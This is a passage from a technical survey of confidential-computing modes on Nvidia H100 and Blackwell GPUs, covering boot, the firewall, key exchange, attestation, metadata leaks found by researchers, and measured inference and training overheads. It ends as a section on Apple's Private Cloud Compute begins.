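Slalom had to disguise its matrix products because no commercial GPU of 2018 had a protected mode. Two research projects proposed adding one by changing the hardware. Graviton (2018) modified the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the CPU, and HIX (2019) modified the connection between the CPU and GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of both. Nvidia's chips are proprietary, so the Graviton team could test its design only in emulation, and HIX gave no protection against hardware attacks on the PCIe link or on GPU memory. Other groups tried to secure existing GPUs. SAGE used an SGX enclave to check the GPU from outside, and Honeycomb analysed each GPU program before letting it load.

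Nvidia could change its own chips, and it started from a protection that its GPUs already used for playing films. These GPUs keep decrypted frames in a protected area of memory, and only the engine that drives the display can send them outside it. Nvidia adapted this protection for its A100 GPU, and Microsoft offered it as a limited preview in 2022. The A100 version kept the user's data confidential but not the user's code, and it did not guarantee the integrity of either.

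The H100, from the Hopper generation, was the first commercial GPU with a full confidential mode. Nvidia opened the mode to early users in July 2023 and to everyone in February 2024, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). The next generation, Blackwell, keeps the design and adds encrypted links between GPUs. Rubin, which follows Blackwell, extends the design to a whole rack.

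A GPU in this mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, on either Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023) explains that Nvidia chose virtual machines over SGX because nothing runs on the GPU without Nvidia's driver. A confidential virtual machine can contain the driver, but a program in an SGX enclave cannot call it.

### Boot and the firewall

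The cloud company's software turns on confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resetting the GPU. The user does not trust this software, but the GPU later reports which mode it is in, so the host cannot pass off an ordinary GPU as a confidential one. The reset also wipes the GPU's memory, registers and any keys from the previous customer. The host cannot reach the memory or registers over PCIe until the wipe is complete.

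Three small processors on the chip then start in turn, each checking the next. Code in read-only memory checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which starts first. On some boards a separate Microchip controller checks the firmware too. When the virtual machine starts, its Nvidia driver sends the FSP two programs for the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the GPU's resources. The FSP confirms that Nvidia signed them and launches the GSP. The GSP then starts SEC2, a security controller that decrypts data and verifies commands.

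Gu and colleagues could not see how the GSP checks SEC2, because the check happens entirely inside the chip. Nvidia's accounts also differ on which processor sets up the confidential mode and performs attestation. According to a 2023 conference talk, the FSP does both, while according to the company's patents, SEC2 does. Both processors are inside the trusted boundary, so the difference does not affect security.

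During boot, before the virtual machine's driver contacts the GPU, the firmware also sets up a firewall. On an ordinary machine, an administrator can read and change the GPU's control registers and access its memory through address ranges exposed over PCIe. The firewall hides nearly all the registers and blocks the host from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory.

To measure the effect on the registers, Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the whole 16 MB register window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, on one H100 in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. The number of reads that returned a non-zero value fell from roughly 333,000 (7.94%) to 1,042. In confidential mode 99.78% returned zero, so an attacker cannot tell a hidden register from an empty one. Nvidia does not publish what the registers do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to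 explain the 1,042 that stay readable.

Inside the GPU, the counterpart to the firewall is a restriction on where each engine may write. The compute engines, which do the arithmetic, cannot read or write outside the protected region. The copy engines move data in and out and use hardware to encrypt whatever leaves.

### The handshake and its 44 keys

The driver and the GPU now need a shared key, but their only connection runs through equipment that the host controls. They establish the key using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol for authenticating devices inside a computer. SPDM includes a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret even if someone else reads every message.

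For example, suppose the driver and the GPU publicly agree on the numbers 5 and 23. The driver picks a secret 3 and sends 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. The GPU picks a secret 7 and sends 17, the remainder when 5⁷ = 78,125 is divided by 23. The driver then raises 17 to the power 3, the GPU raises 10 to the power 7, and both get 14 as the remainder after dividing by 23. An eavesdropper sees 5, 23, 10 and 17, and would have to work out one of the secret powers to find 14. That is easy with numbers this small but infeasible at the sizes real systems use.

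From this master secret the two sides derive all their other keys. Gu and colleagues counted 44:

| Processor on the GPU | Keys | What they protect |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | 6 | Management messages and memory transfers in each direction, and two kinds of fault report |
| SEC2 | 6 | Commands that launch work or wipe memory, and data sent to SEC2 |
| Copy engines | 32 | Bulk data, with four keys for each of eight engines |

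Each copy engine uses separate keys for data entering and leaving the GPU, with one pair for the user's software and another for the operating system's kernel drivers. A stolen key therefore exposes only one kind of traffic.

The keys last as long as the driver stays loaded. The GPU accepts only one driver session per boot, so if the driver exits, the GPU locks until the next reset wipes it. Operators have to keep the driver running even when no program is using the GPU.

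### Attestation from a key in the chip

The key exchange alone does not prove to the driver that it is communicating with a real GPU. A hypervisor could pose as the GPU, agree on a key with the driver and read everything that followed. Attestation prevents this by tying the device at the other end to a key that only a real GPU has.

Nvidia burns a private key into each GPU during manufacture. According to an Nvidia post about the Blackwell chips, software, firmware and the host never have access to it. At boot, the GPU measures certain security fuses, derives a second key pair from the measurements, and uses the permanent key to sign a certificate for the new pair. It then signs attestation reports with the second private key.

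A checking program inside the virtual machine, the verifier, works through the evidence:

1. It collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. They link the attestation key to the individual chip, then to the GPU model and finally to Nvidia.
2. It replaces the last certificate, Nvidia's root, with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one.
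3. It checks each signature and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any certificate.
4. It requests the report, which holds 64 measurement records and the versions of the driver and firmware, and checks the signature.
5. It downloads Nvidia's signed lists of expected measurements for those versions and compares them with the report, record by record.

If everything matches, the user can mark the GPU as ready and CUDA programs can start. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running general computations on its GPUs.

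The GPU's measurements cover its security fuses, firmware, operating mode, and the state of its firewall and debugging ports. They do not identify the model or the inference server, which the virtual machine's own measurement covers, so a remote user needs evidence about both the CPU and the GPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe how Microsoft Azure can add the GPU's measurements to the virtual machine's record, so that one set of evidence covers the whole platform. Nvidia also runs a remote service that checks the CPU and GPU evidence together. The check normally happens once, at startup, so it does not slow individual requests. It is reliable only if the signing keys are secure, and the TEE.fail attack later forged evidence of this kind.

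The arrangement also puts a lot of trust in one company. Nvidia makes the chip, signs the firmware, publishes the expected measurements and runs the revocation service. Its firmware is mostly closed, so outsiders can't check it with a reproducible build.

### One prompt's journey

Suppose a user sends a 500-token prompt to a service on an H100. The prompt travels over TLS into the confidential virtual machine, where the server decrypts it and converts it to token IDs. At four bytes each, the IDs take up 2,000 bytes.

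The GPU cannot fetch the 2,000 bytes directly, because the CPU blocks outside devices from the virtual machine's private memory. Nvidia's driver instead encrypts them and copies the ciphertext to a bounce buffer, a piece of ordinary memory that the virtual machine shares with the host. The CPU does this encryption in software, with help from its AES instructions, as Yang, Sonji and Jog confirmed in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. A copy engine on the GPU reads the buffer over PCIe, decrypts the data and writes it into the protected region. The weights arrived by the same route when the service started. An attacker who tried Hermes on the PCIe link would now record only ciphertext.

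The cipher is AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, which attaches a tag to each message. If even one bit changes, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message. Each side keeps its own count of messages and feeds it into the encryption. If a malicious host records message 7 and resends it when the GPU expects message 8, the GPU decrypts it using the number 8, so the tag does not match. The count also makes identical prompts produce different ciphertexts.

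The commands that start the computation need protection too. In ordinary mode the CPU and GPU share the command queues, but the firewall prevents this in confidential mode. Gu and colleagues traced the replacement in the driver for unified memory, the CUDA feature that moves data between CPU and GPU memory automatically. The driver first sends signed commands to SEC2 to set up 16 pairs of queues inside the protected region. It then encrypts each batch of commands, and one of these queues decrypts the batch inside the GPU and launches it. The part of CUDA that launches users' own programs is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see which keys it used but had to infer the rest, which they expect to be similar.

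The compute engines then run the model on plaintext at full speed. When they produce a token, a copy engine encrypts it with the key for outgoing data and writes it to a bounce buffer. The driver decrypts it in private memory, the server turns it into text, and TLS protects it on the way to the user. The exchange between GPU and CPU repeats for every token.

### Whether GPU memory is encrypted

Sources differ on whether the prompt and weights are encrypted in the GPU's memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that both are encrypted. Yang and colleagues state that the H100's memory is not encrypted, and Gu and colleagues write that code and data must be in plaintext there for the GPU to process them.

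The second account is right. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the GPU decrypting the contents of the bounce buffers and then processing them. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud likewise attribute the protected region's security to hardware firewalls, which is why the GPU can work at full speed. The stray phrase about keys probably refers to the ones that protect data as it moves in and out. The CPU, by contrast, encrypts everything it writes to a confidential virtual machine's main memory.

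The firewall stops software from reading the GPU's plaintext, and the packaging makes a physical attack hard. Main memory sits on removable modules, so an attacker can place a device between a module and the processor. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is instead a stack of chips inside the GPU's package, connected to the GPU by wiring in a layer of silicon. Yang and colleagues explain that designers assume these connections are too small to tap or alter. Gu and colleagues add that opening the package is likely to destroy the chip. Their threat model, like Nvidia's, excludes such attacks.

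Relying on the packaging is reasonable against a dishonest technician, but it assumes that tapping the memory takes too much money and skill, whereas encryption would leave an attacker with only ciphertext even after a successful tap. The argument also depends on the type of memory. It does not apply to the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, which also supports the confidential mode, because that card's memory chips are outside the GPU package, on the circuit board.

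### Probing a closed system

Most of what outsiders know about the inner workings of Nvidia's confidential GPUs comes from a study that Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University presented at MLSys 2026. Nvidia publishes overviews of the design but few details, and has released the source code of only some components.

The researchers added logging to Nvidia's open-source kernel drivers to see which GPU processor each request went to. CUDA is closed-source, so they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library it uses, and recorded every call to it. They also read the shared buffers from the hypervisor, as a malicious host would. They compared the results with Nvidia's patents to work out what each component does. The test machine had AMD processors and eight H100s, but they could assign only one GPU to a virtual machine.

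They examined six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Management messages | Commands to the GSP and its replies | Locations, queue positions and message headers |
| GSP memory transfers | Blocks of up to 4,096 bytes | How long each transfer takes |
| Unified memory | Commands that move data automatically | Fixed set-up commands, plus queue pointers and signals that it can alter |
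| Memory wiping | Commands to erase freed memory | The commands, plus completion signals that it can alter |
| Memory faults | Error reports | A pointer that moves with each fault |
| CUDA programs | The user's data and code | Unclear, because the software is closed |

The clearest leak was in the management messages. The driver encrypts each message's content but leaves the surrounding records in plaintext, including a table of 129 memory addresses that gives the location of every slot in the message queues. An attacker first has to find this table in the virtual machine's memory, which was 64 GB in the test. Because the table's first entry is its own address, the attacker can read the start of each 4,096-byte page and look for a value that matches the page's address. The attacker can then follow the queues and watch messages arrive. The headers show how many slots a message fills, and for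 messages that fill more than one, Gu and colleagues could infer the type of command with high accuracy.

The researchers timed 4,394 memory transfer operations over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time because the fixed time needed to send the command dominated. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so an observer can tell large transfers from small ones. The researchers suggest making every operation take the same time or adding random delays.

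The weakness in memory wiping comes from SEC2's hardware, which can decrypt but not encrypt. The driver signs its wiping commands, so the host cannot change them, but the signal that a wipe has finished is unprotected. A host that forged this signal might cause the driver to treat old data as erased when it was not. Gu and colleagues raise the risk of tampering with these signals but do not demonstrate an attack. The unified memory driver has a similar gap in its first set-up step, but there the worst outcome is that the GPU does not work, because SEC2 still checks the signature on each command. Denial of service is outside the threat model.

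They did not recover any prompts, weights or answers through any of the six paths. In their conference slides, they conclude that the mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it".

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's product security team, but neither the paper nor the slides record a reply. Some of the design was already changing, as newer drivers sign wiping commands with a dedicated key instead of one that also served other purposes.

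A flaw in the virtual machine would do more damage than any of these leaks. The virtual machine holds the prompt and weights before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's setup, so anyone who breaks into it gets the GPU's contents as well. Researchers have published many such flaws in both SEV-SNP and TDX.

### Doing without bounce buffers

Several of the exposed records exist only because the driver has to pass everything through shared memory and decide, item by item, what to encrypt. Blackwell GPUs can in principle avoid this by using a newer set of standards, under which the virtual machine checks the GPU and then accepts it into its trusted boundary. The GPU can then read private memory directly, and the hardware at both ends encrypts the PCIe link.

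This needs support from the CPU, the GPU, the firmware and the operating system. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained its first support for the encrypted link in version 6.19, in February 2026.

### What the mode disables

Confidential mode disables performance counters, as TEEs on the CPU also do, because an attacker could use them to infer what a program is doing. It also disables JTAG, a hardware port for debugging chips. In this mode, the small management computer that lets technicians control a data-centre server remotely can read little about the GPU beyond its general health, and two GPUs can't exchange data directly over PCIe.

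Developers who need the counters can use a third setting, DevTools. The attestation report records this setting, so a client can detect it and should refuse to send secrets to a GPU in that mode.

### Several GPUs at once

Each H100 in the test machine had 80 GB of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights would not fit in eight of them. Large models therefore run across many GPUs, which exchange activations over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. Activations can reveal the prompt, as the attack in *SpliTEE* showed.

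In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented a design for encrypting traffic between H100 GPUs. The sending GPU would encrypt the data and write it to unprotected memory on the receiving GPU, which would decrypt it into its protected region. NVIDIA instead released a mode called Protected PCIe, which assigns all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches between them to one virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext for speed. The plaintext stays inside the server, but someone who could tap the links or switches could read it.

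Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine, but software support came later than the chips. Nvidia's (2025) release notes from August listed Blackwell only in single-GPU configurations. Nvidia's later post on Blackwell lists encrypted NVLink on its B200 and B300 servers, and reports a throughput loss of at most 7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights.

Rubin removes the eight-GPU limit. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection between the chips. Nvidia also makes the CPUs, so customers have to trust Nvidia for both the processor and the accelerator, instead of trusting Intel or AMD for the processor.

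## The measured cost of confidential inference on H100 and Blackwell GPUs

Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts data moving in and out of the GPU but not the computation on it, so a program that stays on the GPU should slow down little, while one that keeps exchanging data with the CPU should slow down a lot. Yang and colleagues found this pattern on an H100 under Intel TDX. Across a set of standard GPU programs, computations took 0.48% longer in confidential mode, while copies took 5.8 times as long on average.

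In published tests, confidential mode reduces language model performance by anywhere from under 1% to almost 90%. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports the largest loss, from running a 132 GB model on an H100 with 80 GB of memory. The server had to keep fetching weights from the CPU's memory, and confidential mode cut throughput (tokens generated per second across all users) by up to 88.2%. Most services keep the whole model on the GPU, so studies that do the same give a better idea of the slowdown a customer would see.

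### Llama 2 on protected CPUs and on an H100

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights on servers with two Intel processors each. They compared bare hardware, an ordinary virtual machine, a TDX machine and an SGX enclave. On one processor, SGX reduced throughput by 4.8 to 6.2% and TDX by 5.5 to 10.7%. The ordinary virtual machine, which has no such protection, reduced it by 1.8 to 5.4%, so security accounts for only part of TDX's loss.

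When a model needed both processors, TDX's losses grew to 12 to 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. The hardware encrypts everything that passes between the two processors, and the TEE software placed data without regard to which processor would use it. The 70-billion-parameter model, which was too big for one processor's memory, missed the study's target of 200 milliseconds per word.

For the GPU tests, the researchers ran only the smallest model, using vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, on H100s rented from Microsoft Azure. Confidential mode cut throughput by 4.4 to 7.5%. The loss shrank with longer prompts and larger batches (groups of requests that the GPU processes together). Launching work and copying data take about the same time whatever the batch size, so they become a smaller share of the total time. The researchers rented one type of virtual machine with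 confidential mode and another without it, so the two runs may have used different physical computers.

The GPU was much faster than the CPUs but not always cheaper. At Google Cloud's prices for the CPU machines, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPUs when batches were small. The costs were equal at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also favoured the GPU. Intel supplied hardware and funding for the study, a possible source of bias in its finding that a CPU can be the better buy.

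### An H100 under growing load

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested heavier traffic in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, using a Google Cloud machine with one H100. They ran Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only a fraction of its weights for each token.

Wang and colleagues first sent requests at a fixed rate, ten a second for Mistral and five for Qwen. Confidential mode cut Mistral's throughput from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second and Qwen's from 994 to 820, losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the confidential-mode throughput instead of the ordinary throughput.

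Confidential mode raised the average time to the first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen, but these figures mostly reflect time spent waiting in a queue. The published averages imply answers of about 1,000 tokens, so the Mistral server could finish about 1.5 requests a second in ordinary mode, while ten arrived every second. Users waited an average of 280 seconds for the first token in ordinary mode and 341 seconds in confidential mode. No real service would run so overloaded, and the percentages are a poor guide to the delay on a server with spare capacity.

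In the other test, a new request started whenever one finished, so the number in progress stayed constant. Throughput was 10 to 17% lower in confidential mode. The Qwen server's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests a second with 32 in progress in confidential mode, but kept rising to 1.01 with 40 in ordinary mode. With 32 in progress, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. An operator who measured only at light load would buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity as a starting point. They did not identify what caused the slowdown.

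### Paired runs on eight Blackwell GPUs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with an Intel Xeon processor and eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential inference. Each comparison used the same GPUs, the same disks and identical copies of the model, and changed only the GPU's confidential setting and whether the virtual machine used TDX.

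They also restarted the server between runs, because earlier programs could leave a confidential GPU in a slow state. One early test without restarting showed a 16% loss on a workload that actually loses 2%. Most of the results below come from SGLang, an open-source server like vLLM. The patched versions include changes that Nvidia proposed for confidential mode.

| Model and software | GPUs | Throughput loss |
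|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unpatched SGLang | 1 | 34 to 39% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM, batch of 8 | 1 | 33% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, unpatched SGLang | 1 | 1.7 to 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang, 1 to 32 requests at once | 1 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 2,048-token answers | 8 | 2.8 to 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched SGLang, 256-token answers | 8 | 14.4% |

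Asad and Grunseid explain this range with a model of two overheads. One is a fixed overhead each time the CPU gives the GPU work or waits for a result, and the other is an overhead for each byte the GPUs send one another. Software can remove most of the fixed overhead. The per-byte overhead depends on how the operator divides the neural network among the GPUs and on what users request.

### The cost of launching work

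The CPU directs the GPU by launching kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as a matrix product. On the B200, a launch took 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because the command then has to travel through an encrypted channel. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds in both modes. Confidential mode therefore lengthens each step by about 12 microseconds for every kernel launched.

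To test the formula, Asad and Grunseid wrote a program that imitates decoding, the stage in which a model generates its output one token at a time. Its model has 36 layers with five matrix products each, plus a final product that scores the possible next tokens, so each step takes 181 kernel launches. The program ran each step both by launching the kernels one by one and by first recording them all as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can replay with a single command.

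| Time per step, in microseconds | Ordinary | Confidential | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 separate launches | 2,644 | 6,358 | 3,714 |
| One graph | 2,500 | 2,589 | 89 |

Confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long with separate launches, but added less than 4% with a graph. On an ordinary GPU, the graph saves only 144 microseconds a step, so developers have had little reason to record everything in a graph.

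The formula predicts an increase of 181 × 12 = 2,172 microseconds, but the measured increase was 3,714. Asad and Grunseid do not account for the remaining 1,542 microseconds. Copying the chosen token back to the CPU cannot explain the difference, since the graph version makes the same copy and its time rose by only 89 microseconds in total. The CPU can prepare a launch while the GPU is still busy, but that would make the increase smaller than the formula predicts.

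The remaining delay must have come from the launches themselves, at an average of about 20 extra microseconds each. Asad and Grunseid describe 12 microseconds as a minimum and measured about 31 per launch when all eight GPUs belonged to one confidential machine. The decoding test used a single GPU, so the 31-microsecond figure does not apply directly, but it shows that launch overhead varies. The most likely explanation is that launching a real matrix product adds more overhead than the bare launch in the first test.

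Asad and Grunseid then checked the formula on a real server. On vLLM, a batch of eight requests to Qwen3.5-9B took 4.51 milliseconds per step in ordinary mode and 6.79 in confidential mode. vLLM breaks its graphs at every attention layer, which leaves about 185 launches per step. At 12 microseconds each, these add about 2.2 milliseconds, close to the measured difference of 2.28. Asad and Grunseid call this an exact match, but they calculated the 185 by dividing the slowdown by 12 microseconds, and the paper gives no separate count of launches, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the formula than it appears.

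Other evidence also points to a delay at each launch, though it doesn't confirm the exact size. Yang and colleagues found that launches on an H100 took 1.42 times as long in confidential mode, a much smaller increase than on the B200. They traced most of the increase to the extra calls that a TDX machine makes to the software outside it. Nvidia says that launch delays often slow inference more than slower copying does.

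### Waiting for the last token

At the end of each step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU to send them to users. Modern servers start the next step during this copy, a technique called overlap scheduling. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program that requested it, so the GPU sits idle. With 64 concurrent requests to Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 74% of the time in ordinary mode and 57% in confidential mode, and throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second.

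Nemotron-3-Super lost only 1.7 to 2.8% on the same server program. Its design makes each step depend on the one before, so SGLang cannot overlap steps in either mode, and turning on confidential mode does not remove any speedup from overlapping.

Asad and Grunseid fixed the problem by moving the copy to a separate worker thread, which can wait while the main program continues. They also stopped the server from requesting pinned memory, a kind of CPU memory that speeds up copies on ordinary GPUs but that confidential machines do not support. Because confidential mode disables the usual timers, they switched to a different clock for choosing the fastest version of each kernel. The time per token on one GPU then fell from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which matched the ordinary server.

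Comparing the 39% loss with the loss of under 1% overstates what these patches achieve. The 39% loss comes from a model with 8 billion weights and the smaller one from a model with 72 billion, whose steps take longer, so a fixed overhead is a smaller share of each step. Even with the patches, the 72-billion-weight model lost 6.5% in the worst of ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026), who both work for Phala, attribute the slowdown to copies rather than launches. They ran Qwen3.6-27B on vLLM with 128 concurrent requests on a B300, a faster Blackwell GPU, and confidential mode reduced throughput by 26%. Their profile showed that vLLM made six small copies to the GPU in every step, each into newly allocated memory. Each copy took 1,389 microseconds in confidential mode and 32 in ordinary mode. Together, the copies accounted for 1.54 of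 the 1.56 seconds lost.

Six copies with that much overhead add about 8 milliseconds to each step, far more than 185 launches would. Yin and Wang ruled out launches as the cause on their machine, but they tested a bigger model with a much larger batch. Copies and launches probably both add overhead, with launches mattering more when steps are short.

The two teams agree that overlap scheduling should not be the default in confidential mode. When Yin and Wang turned it off with a command-line option, throughput on the B300 rose from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens a second, which closed 57% of the gap to the 4,522 measured in ordinary mode with overlap on. With overlap off in both modes, the difference was about 1%. Most of their B300 figures come from single runs.

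### Encrypted traffic between GPUs

When a model is spread over several GPUs, encryption slows the data they exchange. In tests on four B200s, encrypting the NVLink connection reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by about 11 to 18%. Very short messages took 14.5 microseconds, up from 3.7. Asad and Grunseid put the loss at 10% for collective operations, in which all the GPUs exchange data at once, but in their measurements the most common of these operations fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a loss of about 16%.

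How much of this a user notices depends on how the operator divides the model. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every matrix, and the GPUs add up their partial results after each layer. While the model reads the prompt, these sums cover every prompt token, so the GPUs exchange a lot of data and the connection limits the speed. While the model writes its response, each request adds only one token per step, and the exchange mostly fits into time the GPU would spend waiting for its memory anyway.

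Confidential mode therefore reduces throughput most when answers are short. Asad and Grunseid sent 1,024-token prompts to MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, and varied the length of the answers. Confidential mode lowered throughput by 14.4% with 256-token answers, 10.1% with 512 and 7.0% with 1,024. With 2,048 tokens, a single run gave a loss of 1.1%, but two later sets of five runs in each mode gave 3.6% and 2.8%. Single runs can be off by about two percentage points.

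Running the model on four B200s instead of eight reduced the loss to 1.5%, and the four produced 94% as many tokens per second as the eight. An operator can also avoid tensor parallelism in the attention layers by giving each GPU its own requests. With this setup, Qwen3.5-397B lost 11.1% with prompts of 4,000 tokens and 1.9% with prompts of 32,000. MiniMax-M2.7, with its attention layers split in two, had a loss that rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as prompts got longer. The two tests used different models, so the division of work may not be the only reason for the difference.

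### Training

Training uses many GPUs that exchange data constantly, so the overhead per byte accounts for most of the slowdown. Asad and Grunseid trained two of their company's own models on all eight B200s. A step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-weight model and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights. Their headline figure of 10 to 13% is based on these results. They attribute the whole increase to encrypted traffic between the GPUs.

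The headline leaves out a third result. Training the 41-billion-weight model in FP8, an eight-bit number format, took 24% longer per step in confidential mode. The paper recommends training in the more precise bf16 format.

On a single GPU, batch size matters more. When Yang and colleagues trained six image classifiers on an H100, confidential computing reduced throughput by an average of 24% with 64 images per batch and 7.3% with 1,024.

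### Start-up, attestation and several machines

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long a confidential server takes to start, how long attestation takes or how fast data moves between machines. Other studies provide some of this data.

Start-up can be slow because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link to the GPU. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, a 59 GB model, with vLLM's standard loader. They cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that opens eight encrypted channels in advance and uses them in parallel. Part of the gain was unrelated to encryption, since running the standard loader with eight threads reduced the time to 57 seconds. Slow loading matters most to a service that keeps switching models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) found in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* that latency in such a service on an H100 was 20 to 30% lower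 without confidential mode.

A related delay occurs when a server moves a paused conversation's stored attention data to the CPU's memory and back. In Yin and Wang's test on the B300, this delay raised the time to the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Turning off overlap scheduling reduced that time to 413 milliseconds.

Attestation is much quicker. In *EnclaveX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) timed 100 checks of a TDX machine with an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and found an average of 1.16 seconds. The verifier ran on the same computer, and they had to skip part of the check because the hardware was a pre-production model. Attestation would take somewhat longer in a real service, but it happens only at start-up.

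The most serious performance gap seems to be in traffic between machines. On an ordinary cluster, network cards read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through both machines' CPUs. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes a second for confidential GPU machines, compared with 40 without the protection. Large services often use separate groups of machines to process prompts and generate answers, so they have to send each request's attention data across the network. Asad and Grunseid say that confidential mode makes this harder, but give no figure.

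TDISP is one of the standards that should remove the need for bounce buffers, but according to *CVM-Store* (2026), hardware that supports it is not yet widely available.

### Sellers' figures and independent ones

Several of these measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Nvidia sells the chips and advertises "near-native performance", and Confidential.ai and Phala sell services that run on them. Tinfoil (2026), another seller, noted that Nvidia's technical brief for Blackwell claimed almost identical throughput without publishing the measurements, though Nvidia has published some figures in a separate post.

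| Study | GPU | Models | Throughput loss | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B | 4.4 to 7.5% | ETH Zurich, with Intel's support |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B | 10 to 18% | Mozilla |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 26 to 43% | TU Dresden and the software company Scontain |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Several | 1 to 3% tuned, 33 to 39% untuned | Confidential.ai |
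| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several, at full load | 13 to 28% untuned | Phala |
| Nvidia | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5% | Nvidia |

Schambach and colleagues report throughput losses of 35.0% to 62.8%, which are larger than the table shows. Their delay between tokens grew by 35.2 to 73.9%, which would reduce throughput by only 26 to 43%, so they probably divided by the slower speed, as Wang and colleagues did. Even losses of 26 to 43% are well above those from ETH Zurich, although both teams used small models on the same generation of GPU. Schambach's team used prompts and answers of only 128 tokens, and its losses were largest with one request at a time. The two teams also used different server software, but neither study isolated the effect of that difference.

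The sellers' figures are not all low. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), also from Phala, puts the loss below 7% for most queries, close to what ETH Zurich found a year later. Phala's Blackwell results are much worse, because the faster GPU finishes its part sooner and the encrypted link takes up a larger share of each step.

The choice of workload does more to make the products look good. Confidential.ai's figure of 1 to 3% is for answers of 2,048 tokens, and its own tests show 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens, about the length of a short email. Nvidia tested a very large model on patched software, which suits confidential mode well. Its post says it measured the time to the first token, but its results table leaves that out. The independent studies found some of their biggest slowdowns in that measure, with increases of 11 to 38% in the Dresden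 study. However, they tested only Hopper GPUs, and the Blackwell figures in the table all come from companies that sell the chips or services built on them.

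## Apple's Private Cloud Compute, on its own chips and on Google Cloud

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. It hides who sent a request, whereas a confidential GPU only protects the data inside one server. The user's device also checks the server's attestation report, which few owners could do themselves. PCC opened in 2024 on servers built around Apple's own chips, and in June 2026 Apple began extending it to machines in Google's data centres.

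Apple Intelligence handles many requests on the device and sends others to PCC. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on iPhones and Macs to see which requests it sends. On macOS 15.4, the Mac proofread and rewrote text locally but used PCC to summarize it or turn it into a table. The system decides this without telling the user, and no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to the local models.

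### Five requirements and how Apple enforces them

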